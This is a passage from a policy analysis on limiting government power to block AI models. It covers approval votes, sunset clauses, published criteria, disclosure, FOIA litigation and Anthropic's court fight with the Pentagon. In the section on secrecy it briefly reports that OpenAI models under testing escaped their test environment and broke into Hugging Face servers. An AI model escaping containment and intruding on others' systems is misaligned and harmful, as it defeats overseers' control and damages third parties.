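An official could also let an order lapse on the 29th day and issue a new one. Presidents have replaced one declared emergency with another for legitimate reasons. In 2012 President Obama declared a new emergency to protect Russian assets tied to a uranium agreement, and an earlier emergency covering the same property expired a year later. A law on AI vetoes would have to forbid a second order on the same facts unless Congress had approved it.

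### Approving the grounds instead of each veto

Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 gives Parliament a say over the reasons for a veto. Ministers can intervene in a merger only on public interest grounds listed in the act, such as media plurality. A minister who wants to use a new ground can begin intervening at once, but must ask Parliament to add it to the list. An order adding a ground lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days.

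In September 2008 the bank HBOS was close to collapse, and Lloyds TSB agreed to buy it. Ministers wanted the merger to go ahead despite the damage to competition, so they proposed a new ground, the stability of the financial system, which Parliament approved in October. The Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator, advised that the merger might harm competition, but the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, cleared the merger on the new ground a week after that ground took effect. In 2020 Parliament approved another ground, the ability to deal with public health emergencies.

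Parliament approved both grounds, so the rule has not yet stopped a minister. British governments normally have a majority in the House of Commons, which makes a refusal unlikely. But the rule still requires a minister to state a general reason in public, and that reason then applies to every company. A minister with a grudge would find it awkward to ask Parliament to approve a ground that applied to only one critic.

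This approach would suit an AI law that lists particular dangers. If the list covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new model turned out to be dangerous in some other way, the government could block it and ask Congress to add the danger within a month. Congress would vote on a few general questions instead of every model. But it would have no say when an official cited a listed danger in bad faith, for example by exaggerating a minor flaw in a critic's model.

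### When the legislature is the abuser

Legislators can have the same bad motives as presidents. A senator might oppose a justified block because the developer employs people in the senator's state, or support an unjustified one because a rival developer employs people there. Members of a majority party may also enjoy voting against a chief executive who has criticised them.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named the Chinese company ByteDance and required it to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Supporters cited Chinese access to Americans' data, though some had also complained about the political content that users saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The Constitution bars Congress from punishing a named person or company without a trial, but courts have been reluctant to treat security restrictions on a company as punishment.

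Approval by Congress can make an abusive veto harder to overturn. A judge who would doubt a commerce secretary's claim of danger may defer when both chambers have endorsed it. To reduce this risk, an approval resolution could state that it only extends the veto's time limit and leaves every legal objection open to the company.

The TikTok law also shows that a vote in Congress does not force a president to act. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times. An approval rule also gives Congress nothing to vote on when a president decides not to veto an ally's model.

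### Sunset clauses that took effect

If the legislature does nothing, an approval rule stops a single veto, and a sunset clause ends the veto power itself. Some British golden shares are among the clearest examples of sunset clauses. When the government privatised the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales in 1990, it kept a share in each that could stop a takeover until 31 March 1995. The shares expired on schedule, and within a few years other companies had bought most of the 12. The government's shares in two large electricity generators, National Power and PowerGen, had no expiry date. In 1996 ministers relied on the National Power share to stop Southern, an American company, from bidding for the generator.

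The government's share in Jaguar is a less straightforward case. The government privatised the carmaker in 1984 and kept a share that stopped anyone from owning more than 15 per cent of the company until the end of 1990. In autumn 1989 Ford was buying Jaguar shares in the hope of taking it over, while Jaguar's managers were negotiating a smaller partnership with General Motors. On 31 October, 14 months before the restriction was due to end, the trade and industry secretary, Nicholas Ridley, surprised the company by announcing that the government would give up its share if Jaguar's shareholders agreed. Ford agreed to buy Jaguar for about £1.6 billion two days later.

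The approaching deadline had already weakened the share, because Ford could have waited for it to expire. But when a minister gives up a veto can decide which bidder wins, and Ridley's announcement helped Ford at the expense of General Motors. Ridley was committed to free markets, and there is no good evidence that he meant to favour Ford. The example still shows that a sunset clause limits only how long a minister can hold a veto, and does not prevent the minister from waiving it early for a favoured company. The golden share in U.S. Steel has no end date, so a president could offer such a waiver at any time.

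The American independent counsel law ended because both parties had come to dislike it. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, with a five-year limit. It let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could dismiss that prosecutor only for good cause. Congress renewed the law in 1983 and 1987. Republicans objected to Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and the law lapsed in 1992. Congress revived it in 1994. Democrats then objected to Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. By 1999 Starr himself was telling the Senate not to renew the law, and it expired that June.

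Repealing the law would have required members to vote openly against investigating officials. The sunset clause let the law expire without that vote, but only after each party had faced investigations under it. The clause did not shorten the investigations that had caused the complaints. A veto over AI developers might not lose support in the same way, because it would target a few companies rather than the leaders of both parties.

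Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed because of a political dispute, not because Congress decided to end it. The section let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order, and the NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An expiry deadline in 2015 helped force Congress to act, and that June it banned the bulk collection and renewed the rest. Section 215 expired in March 2020. Both chambers voted that year to renew it but passed different versions, and Trump, who was angry about the surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto before they could agree. Congress never restored the power.

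### Section 702 and the cost of a deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a closely watched sunset clause in 2026. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. These include messages exchanged with Americans. Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches the collection for an American's messages.

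Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new end date. Congress generally used these renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In 2024, for example, it put into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had adopted the procedures before Congress made them compulsory, so the 2024 law does not account for the whole decline. But officials who expect to need votes for a renewal have a reason to improve their practices beforehand.

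The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, because House leaders had cut the term from five to win over Republican opponents. When it ran out in April 2026, Congress extended the power by 10 days and then, according to The Washington Times (2026), by another 45. On 11 June the House rejected a further extension. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

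The warrant dispute was only part of the reason. Each side also used the renewal to seek something else. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist from a housing agency, was temporarily in charge of the intelligence agencies. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his bill on voter identification and elections, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

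Such bargaining can restrain a president. The Democrats' objection to Pulte was arguably a proper use of a sunset clause, since they were refusing a dangerous power to someone they did not trust with it. But Trump's demand about the election bill had nothing to do with surveillance. If a power to block AI models came up for renewal, a president could likewise make renewal conditional on an unrelated bill, and senators could trade their votes for favours to a developer in their state.

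By early December Congress had still not restored section 702. Senior officials had asked Congress to renew it, and some members of both parties wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Their objection is reasonable, because members are unlikely to reject a defence bill over one surveillance clause. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates insist on major reforms first.

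### Powers that end and orders that continue

Surveillance continued after section 702 lapsed because a court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), phone and internet companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits. The collection can probably continue until 17 March 2027. Roll Call suggests this is partly why Congress lost its sense of urgency.

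The independent counsel law also let prosecutors already at work finish their cases after it expired, and one published his final report in January 2006, more than six years later.

An AI law therefore needs separate time limits for the veto power and for each order issued under it. If only the power expires, an official could issue an order "until further notice" on the last day and leave a company blocked for years. If only the orders expire, as under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials keep a permanent power and can threaten any developer with a new order. The law should also specify what happens to existing orders when the power ends. Letting them run for a few more weeks would protect the public from a blocked model becoming legal overnight because of a dispute in Congress, and it would not give officials another year of control.

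Who can renew an order matters just as much. A secretary who only has to sign a new finding is much like a president renewing a national emergency, which presidents do dozens of times a year. A 90-day order that the secretary can renew alone could easily last for years. A judge or Congress should have to agree to at least the second renewal.

### How short should the term be?

The speed of change in AI is a good reason for the veto law to expire after a short term. A law written for the models of 2026 may use the wrong measure of computing power by 2028, or overlook a danger that nobody foresaw. A two-year limit would force each new Congress to review how officials had used the veto and to correct the rules.

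But Congress would also have to agree on something every two years. The 2024 renewal of section 702 had the shortest of the law's four terms since 2008, not counting brief extensions, and was the only one to end in a lapse. One case is weak evidence, especially since Pulte's appointment and the election bill complicated it. Still, a lapse would do more harm with AI than it has done with section 702 so far, because intelligence agencies already had approval for a year of collection, whereas officials facing a newly discovered danger in a model would need to issue a new order.

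Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting a longer term for the power than for its details. The blocking power could last four years and expire in the year after each presidential election, so that every president had to ask for it again. The technical thresholds could expire after a year or two, but remain in force for a few more months if Congress was late in replacing them. Individual orders would last for weeks.

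Even a well-designed sunset clause fails if officials have another power that does not expire. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the old legal basis for American export controls, had an expiry date and lapsed several times. Presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 under the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", according to the Brennan Center's list. The last of them kept the controls in force for 17 years after the act lapsed, and President Trump renewed that emergency again in August 2025. Similarly, in June 2026 the chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by section 702.

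In 2018, Congress replaced the 1979 act with the Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick cited in June and which has no expiry date. If Congress passed an AI law with strict checks and a four-year limit and then failed to renew it, the checks would expire but the export power would remain. Any limit on using export controls against AI models would therefore have to outlast the rest of the law.

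## Published criteria and mandatory disclosure

A sunset clause limits how long officials hold a power, and published criteria limit what they can use it for while they hold it. Mandatory disclosure lets outsiders check whether officials kept to the criteria. Outsiders can only do this if the government publishes both its criteria and its decisions.

### How criteria restrain an official

Suppose a law lets the government block a model only if it completes at least three of the five stages of a simulated attack on a power grid. A developer can run a similar test before launch and fix any problem it finds. If the government blocks the model anyway, a judge can ask for the test result. If a rival's model completed four stages and is still on sale, the blocked developer has good evidence of unequal treatment. If a critic's model completed only two stages, an official who wanted to punish the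 critic would have to falsify the result or use another power.

The comparison with the rival works only if someone outside the government can see both results. That was not possible when Anthropic compared its blocked model with GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

Precise criteria also have drawbacks. A developer could tune a model to fail the third stage of the test while leaving it dangerous in other ways, and legislators cannot list dangers nobody has thought of. Legislators often deal with both problems by adding a catch-all phrase at the end of the list.

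### The catch-all in the CFIUS statute

The CFIUS statute shows how much a catch-all clause can weaken published criteria. It lists ten specific factors for judging whether a foreign takeover threatens national security, including effects on military production, critical infrastructure and America's technological lead. The eleventh is any other factor the president or the committee finds appropriate, either in general or for a particular deal. The president may consider these factors but does not have to.

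A buyer who studies the ten factors therefore cannot predict the decision. Citing a similar deal that went through does not help much either, because the president can reply that an extra factor mattered in only one of the cases. When Congress was revising the law in 2007, a House committee wrote that it expected the findings to be "objective", as *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* notes. But the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings, so nobody can enforce that expectation.

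Disclosure does not make up for the vague criteria. CFIUS proceedings are confidential, which is why the full U.S. Steel agreement remains unpublished. In the 2014 *Ralls* case, a federal appeals court ruled that a company must at least learn of the decision, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. This helps the company defend itself, but other companies and the public still cannot check whether the president treats similar deals alike.

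Congress could keep a catch-all criterion but limit the harm by requiring officials to publish any new factor within days of first using it and then apply it to every company. Britain has a stricter rule for mergers, under which a new public interest ground lapses unless Parliament approves it.

### Italy's conditions on UniCredit

Italy better shows what criteria can achieve, because it has a detailed legal test and courts that will apply it. Its "golden power" lets the government block deals involving strategic companies, or set conditions on them, even if the state owns no shares. The government created the power in 2012 to replace older golden shares that had broken EU law. For assets such as energy networks, it can act only against an exceptional threat of serious harm to public interests, and only if other national and European rules do not already deal with it. In 2020, the government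 extended the power to banks and insurers because ministers feared that foreigners would buy Italian companies cheaply during the pandemic.

In November 2024 UniCredit, one of Italy's two largest banks, offered about €10 billion in its own shares for a smaller rival, Banco BPM. Both banks have their headquarters in Milan. The European Central Bank, which supervises large banks in the eurozone, authorised the takeover in March 2025. On 18 April Giorgia Meloni's government allowed it on four main conditions, citing national economic security. UniCredit had to:

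- leave Russia almost entirely within nine months
- keep lending in Italy at no less than its current share of deposits for five years
- maintain both banks' lending to Italian infrastructure and similar projects
- keep Anima, a fund manager that Banco BPM had just bought, as heavily invested in Italian securities as before for at least five years

Critics thought the government wanted to protect its own plans for Italian banking. Ministers had hoped that Banco BPM would join Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which the state had rescued in 2017, to form a third large banking group. When UniCredit announced its bid, the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, complained that it had informed the government of the bid but not agreed it with the government, and he mentioned the golden power. Matteo Salvini, who leads Giorgetti's party, the League, called UniCredit a foreign bank. Lombardy, where Banco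 BPM does much of its business, is a League heartland.

UniCredit said it was unclear why the government had used the power on this deal and not on similar Italian deals. One was Monte dei Paschi's bid for the investment bank Mediobanca. The Treasury was then Monte dei Paschi's largest shareholder, so the government had a financial interest in how it treated the two bids.

The Russian condition had a plausible security purpose, and European supervisors had been pressing UniCredit to shrink its Russian business. But if that business endangered Italy, it did so whether or not UniCredit bought Banco BPM, and the condition applied only if UniCredit went ahead with the takeover. A defender of the condition could answer that the golden power lets ministers act only when there is a deal, and that the takeover would have put more Italian savings in the hands of a bank with Russian interests. The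 conditions on lending and on Anima are harder to connect to security. They look like an attempt to direct Italian savings to Italian borrowers.

UniCredit sued, and on 12 July 2025 the regional administrative court in Rome annulled part of the decree. The judges accepted that economic security could justify conditions on a deal between two Italian banks. They upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima. They struck down the condition on project lending and the five-year term of the condition on loans and deposits, because the government had not justified them properly. They did not find that ministers had acted for political reasons. The legal test gave the court a standard for reviewing the decree, as criteria should, but the court read "economic security" broadly enough to leave the most burdensome condition in place.

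The European Commission, which had cleared the takeover on competition grounds in June, was more critical. Under EU merger rules, once the Commission has reviewed a deal, a national government can restrict it only to protect a recognised interest such as public security, and only by proportionate means. Two days after the court's ruling, the Commission told Italy that its conditions might break those rules. In November it opened formal proceedings against the law itself, arguing that the law gave ministers too much discretion over bank mergers and intruded on the European Central Bank's role.

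UniCredit had already withdrawn its bid on 22 July 2025, ten days after the ruling and a day before the offer was due to close. It blamed the uncertainty over the golden power. The bid might have failed even without the conditions, because Banco BPM's board opposed it and Banco BPM's shares traded above the value of UniCredit's offer for long periods.

The criteria did not protect UniCredit. The court corrected two of the four conditions 85 days after the government imposed them, too late for the bank to negotiate a new decree or persuade shareholders. If ministers wanted to stop the deal, they succeeded despite losing part of the case. The ruling and the Commission's proceedings may still restrain the next minister, who will expect to justify each condition. But a company has little reason to challenge the government if a win would mainly help later companies, and an AI developer has even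 less time than a bank to wait for a ruling.

### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain publishes more about its investment veto than the United States does. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister review an acquisition, then set conditions on it, block it or reverse it. Buyers must notify the government of many deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence.

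Before using the power, the government had to publish a statement of how it expected to choose deals for review. The minister must take the statement into account in each case, either House of Parliament can reject it, and the government must review it at least every five years. It describes three kinds of risk: what the target company does, who the buyer is, and how much control the buyer would gain. In the statement, ministers also promise to use the power only for national security. But neither the statement nor the Act defines national security, because ministers wanted to keep the term flexible. Companies can therefore roughly predict which deals will attract attention, but have much less idea what will make the minister block one.

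The minister must also report to Parliament each year. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications, selected 56 deals for full review and made 17 final orders. The year before, the figures were 906, 41 and five. Of the 17 orders, 16 set conditions and one forced a buyer to sell. The report gives figures by sector and by the buyer's country of origin, which would help to reveal a bias against a country or an industry.

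It would not reveal a bias for or against one company. The government publishes a notice of each final order that names the companies and summarises its reasons, usually very briefly. When it blocked the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company in 2022, for example, it explained little more than that the technology had military as well as civilian uses and might help build defence capabilities. Nobody outside the government could tell from the notice how dangerous the technology was or whether a milder condition would have worked.

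The government does not normally publish anything about deals it has reviewed and cleared. If a minister waved through a risky purchase by a party donor, the deal would appear in the annual report only as one more clearance. Journalists and rivals would have no list of cleared deals to compare with the blocked ones.

The British rules are also largely untested as protection against political abuse. There is no clear evidence that a minister has tried to use the Act to punish a critic, and the main court challenge so far came from a buyer with Russian shareholders. Still, an American equivalent would have been a large improvement in June 2026, because it would have required a public notice, with at least a summary of the reasons, for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's private letter to Anthropic.

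### The unpublished White House framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which President Trump had ordered in June, was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Secrecy rules were apparently not the reason, since the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, quotes the remark.

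The next day officials discussed the framework with selected technology companies at the White House, and some details leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open models, which anyone can download and run. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects other details from press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "advanced" or "risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model for 30 days. During that time the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and restrict access even for the developer's own employees.

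If those reports are right, publishing the framework would restrain officials less than its critics hope. Almost any leading model has advanced capabilities that could pose some risk to national security, so the test is nearly as open-ended as the CFIUS catch-all. The useful criteria are in the classified benchmarks that the NSA uses to decide which models meet the test. Publication would at least show developers how vague the framework is and let them quote it to an official who asked for more than it contains.

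The exemption for open models also needs a public explanation. Nobody can recall an open model after release, which is a reason to review it more carefully beforehand. Officials may have thought they could not enforce a review on foreign developers, or that it would burden small American ones. They may also have wanted to help particular companies. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell which of these motives led to the exemption.

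In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. A large developer can prepare months ahead and plan its launch around the review, while a small company building its first advanced model may learn the rules only when officials contact it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

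The administration has shown that it can publish AI rules when it wants to. Trump posted the full safety accord with six technology companies on social media on 29 September, the day he signed it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the accord contains promises by companies, whereas the framework describes what officials will do.

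### Who counts as a trusted partner

A "trusted partner" is a company or agency that may use a new model before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described this status as one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

Officials have not published the list of partners or the criteria for choosing them. As Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit, a company left off the list cannot know why, and independent software developers seem to have no way to apply. Ordinary customers, such as a hospital that buys billing software, also cannot find out whether the supplier has checked the software with the newest model.

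Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a history of making companies compete for favourable treatment and should not simply be trusted to choose fairly. That history is a good reason to ask for the criteria, but it does not show that anyone has misused the list.

Published criteria would be fairly easy to write. Officials could give priority to companies that run hospitals, power grids, banks or widely used software, require them to meet a security standard, and let any company that meets both tests apply. A rejected applicant could then ask which test it had failed.

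### The lawsuit over 30 records

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It also requested the terms of Gold Eagle, the government's clearing house for software vulnerabilities. According to Protect Democracy, only the Office of the National Cyber Director gave a substantive reply within ten days, and it said it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited.

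Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month. It argued that the information loses its value within weeks because each new model goes through a review under rules nobody can examine. Congress also had to decide soon whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about security flaws. A senior official had admitted that Gold Eagle, the main programme that relied on the law, would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections. Members of Congress did not know the programme's terms, and legislators cannot make good use of a sunset clause without knowing what officials have been doing.

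Business people supported the case with sworn statements. They included Tom Chavez (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026), whose firm founds and invests in AI and data companies, and Arthur E. Rothrock (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026). Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued over the export order in June.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce key documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a letter and an index for all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which is based on the letter and index, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full.

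| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

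The national security claim for the framework is surprising, because that exemption covers only properly classified information and an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The claim may still be lawful, since officials can classify a document after somebody requests it if a senior official approves. But a judge would have reason to ask when and why they classified this one, especially as they had already discussed it with companies.

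The claim about internal deliberations also looks weak for a finished document. That exemption protects drafts and advice so that officials can speak frankly, and courts have long held that an agency cannot use it to hide the rules it applies. But the government also invoked a separate privilege for communications with the president, which can cover final documents.

The government offered the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. Trump did not sign the draft in that form, so it cannot give anyone legal authority, though the lawyers' discussion in it might explain where officials thought their authority came from. Bot Mutiny also notes that the index contains no record described as terms for taking part in Gold Eagle.

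In the index, the government says the partner names come from customer lists that AI developers submitted. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials clear them, which fits what OpenAI's chief executive told staff in June. The last message is dated more than two weeks after the lawsuit began, so officials were still clearing partners while they considered whether to reveal the names. The index mentions no record of refusals, so it would not show whether officials had excluded a critic.

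Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Judges have sometimes ordered agencies to act by a fixed date when a public decision was close. Protect Democracy cites cases about the 2020 census, an impeachment and President Bush's warrantless wiretapping. But such an order does not remove an exemption, and an agency can meet the deadline by refusing everything, as the Office of the National Cyber Director did here.

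The refusal came 84 days after the request, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Disclosure on request may help historians of such an order, but it will rarely come in time to help the company. For that, a law would have to require officials to publish without being asked.

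### The security case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If it published its benchmarks, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which attacks American agencies fear most. A detailed explanation for blocking a model might describe a flaw that other models share. If the government named the trusted partners while a model was still restricted, hackers would learn which companies have access to it and could target the ones with the weakest security.

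Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A list of a developer's early users is close to a list of its best customers, which a rival's sales team would find useful.

But these reasons apply only to particular facts about the system. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which official decides, or how a developer can object. A foreign government could not exploit a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy says it wants only the unclassified procedures, terms and names, not the benchmarks. The names are the hardest to publish immediately, but most of the danger in publishing them ends when the model goes on general sale.

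Secrecy also harms security. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators who discover a failure cannot tell whether the government tests for it. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders do not know whether the White House framework includes a test for that behaviour, so they may duplicate the government's work or overlook a gap in it.

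### Between secrecy and publication

Officials can often protect a secret by delaying publication. On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on it, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Both documents explained how the safeguards had failed. American banking law requires the Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its emergency lending window, but only after about two years, when the news can no longer start a run. For AI, officials could publish the partner list when a model goes on general sale, and the reasons for an order once the developer has fixed the flaw.

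A delay in disclosing a decision needs a fixed end. If officials can extend it whenever they see a risk, they will tend to extend it most often for decisions that embarrass them. An extension could require a written reason and approval from someone outside the agency.

Closed reports to Congress are faster. CFIUS already sends Congress a classified annual report and publishes a shorter version. Members of both parties could learn within days why the government had blocked a model and compare its test results with a rival model's. But they could not tell the public what they had read, and a majority loyal to the president might not object. Governments also resist this kind of scrutiny. In 2021 the House of Lords voted to make British ministers report confidentially on their investment decisions to Parliament's intelligence committee, but the government used its majority in the Commons to remove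 the requirement.

A third option is to publish the reasons with the sensitive parts removed. This would force officials to commit to one explanation during the dispute. As the British notices show, officials might remove or omit nearly everything. Congress could set a minimum for disclosure, such as the type of danger, the legal ground, whether officials had tested comparable models, and whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem. None of these details would help an attacker much, and together they would have answered several of the questions that four members of Congress sent Lutnick in June.

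An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department, could check files that nobody else can see. An inspector with a security clearance could examine every review over a year and report whether the president's critics waited longer or failed more often than companies with similar results. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and although a judge later found the dismissals broke the law, she did not reinstate the inspectors. The White House offices that run the AI framework have no inspector general. Congress could give the task to the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss.

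The table matches these options to different kinds of information.

| Information | Main reason for secrecy | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Stages, deadlines, decision-makers, right to object | Very little | Publish before first use |
| Criteria for covered models | Developers could aim just below a threshold | Publish the types of danger; keep test questions and scores classified |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Publish, with a way to apply |
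| Names of trusted partners | Hackers could target them; rivals could approach them | Tell Congress at once; publish on general release |
| Reasons for blocking a model | May reveal a flaw or an intelligence source | Publish a minimum summary; give the full version to Congress |
| Reviews that led to no action | May reveal a danger in a model on sale | Give Congress and an auditor the full list; publish after a delay |

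Disclosure rules, including the British ones, usually omit the information in the last row. Congress could require officials to open a record at the start of every review and add the model's name, the test results, the outcome and the person who decided. An auditor could then find a dangerous model that officials chose not to block, even if no company had complained. Officials could avoid the record by never starting a review of an ally's model, so the law would also have to require a review of every model above a certain level of capability.

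## Review by courts, before and after a veto

Records of how officials treated each developer are most useful if somebody can act on them. A judge can cancel an unfair veto even when the president and a majority in Congress support it. But judges can consider only certain objections, usually defer to officials on national security, and may not rule until the model is outdated.

### What a judge can examine

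A company can challenge a veto by arguing that the law did not give the official this power, that the official skipped a required step, that the evidence does not support the decision, or that the official had a forbidden motive, such as punishing criticism. Judges are most willing to overrule officials about legal powers and required steps, because these are questions of law. When the dispute is about evidence, an American judge normally asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which means roughly that no reasonable official could have made it. A judge can therefore uphold a veto even if he or she thinks it is a mistake.

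Judges defer even more on national security, and this can protect an official with a bad motive. Donald Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States when he was a candidate, and as president he barred travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the travel ban five to four because the order gave a plausible security reason. A year later, in a case that did not involve national security, the Court rejected the commerce secretary's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. His department's records showed that he had chosen the question first and then looked for a reason, and the Court called the reason he gave "contrived".

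The timing of review determines whether a slow court hurts the developer or the government. If a company can sue only after a veto takes effect, its model stays off the market while the court decides. The model stays on sale during that time if the government needs a court order first, as it would under Anthropic's leaked bill. In both cases a judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and for an AI developer this order often matters more than the final ruling.

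### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On 26 February 2026 he publicly rejected Hegseth's three-day ultimatum.

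The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His formal letters, dated 3 March, cited two statutes. A company can challenge its exclusion under the first, a 2010 law, in an ordinary federal court. Challenges under the second, a 2018 law, must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

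The government relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might withdraw a tool during a battle, but Anthropic gave evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested every new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence and instead argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

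Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. She gave the government seven days to appeal before her order took effect. Lin thought the Pentagon's freedom to change suppliers undermined its case. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026).

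### The August ruling and the evidence of motive

Lin's final ruling came on 27 August, 181 days after the announcements. She found that the 2010 law applied to adversaries who might secretly sabotage military systems, not to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. His department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose job was research and engineering, had written it instead.

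To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Besides Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, Lin relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's opinions when they announced the measures. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".
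- Michael's memo described Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrusting it.
- Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
- The department had accepted the same restrictions for about two years, given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and recorded no supply-chain concern.
- Michael wrote on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that a new contract was "very close".

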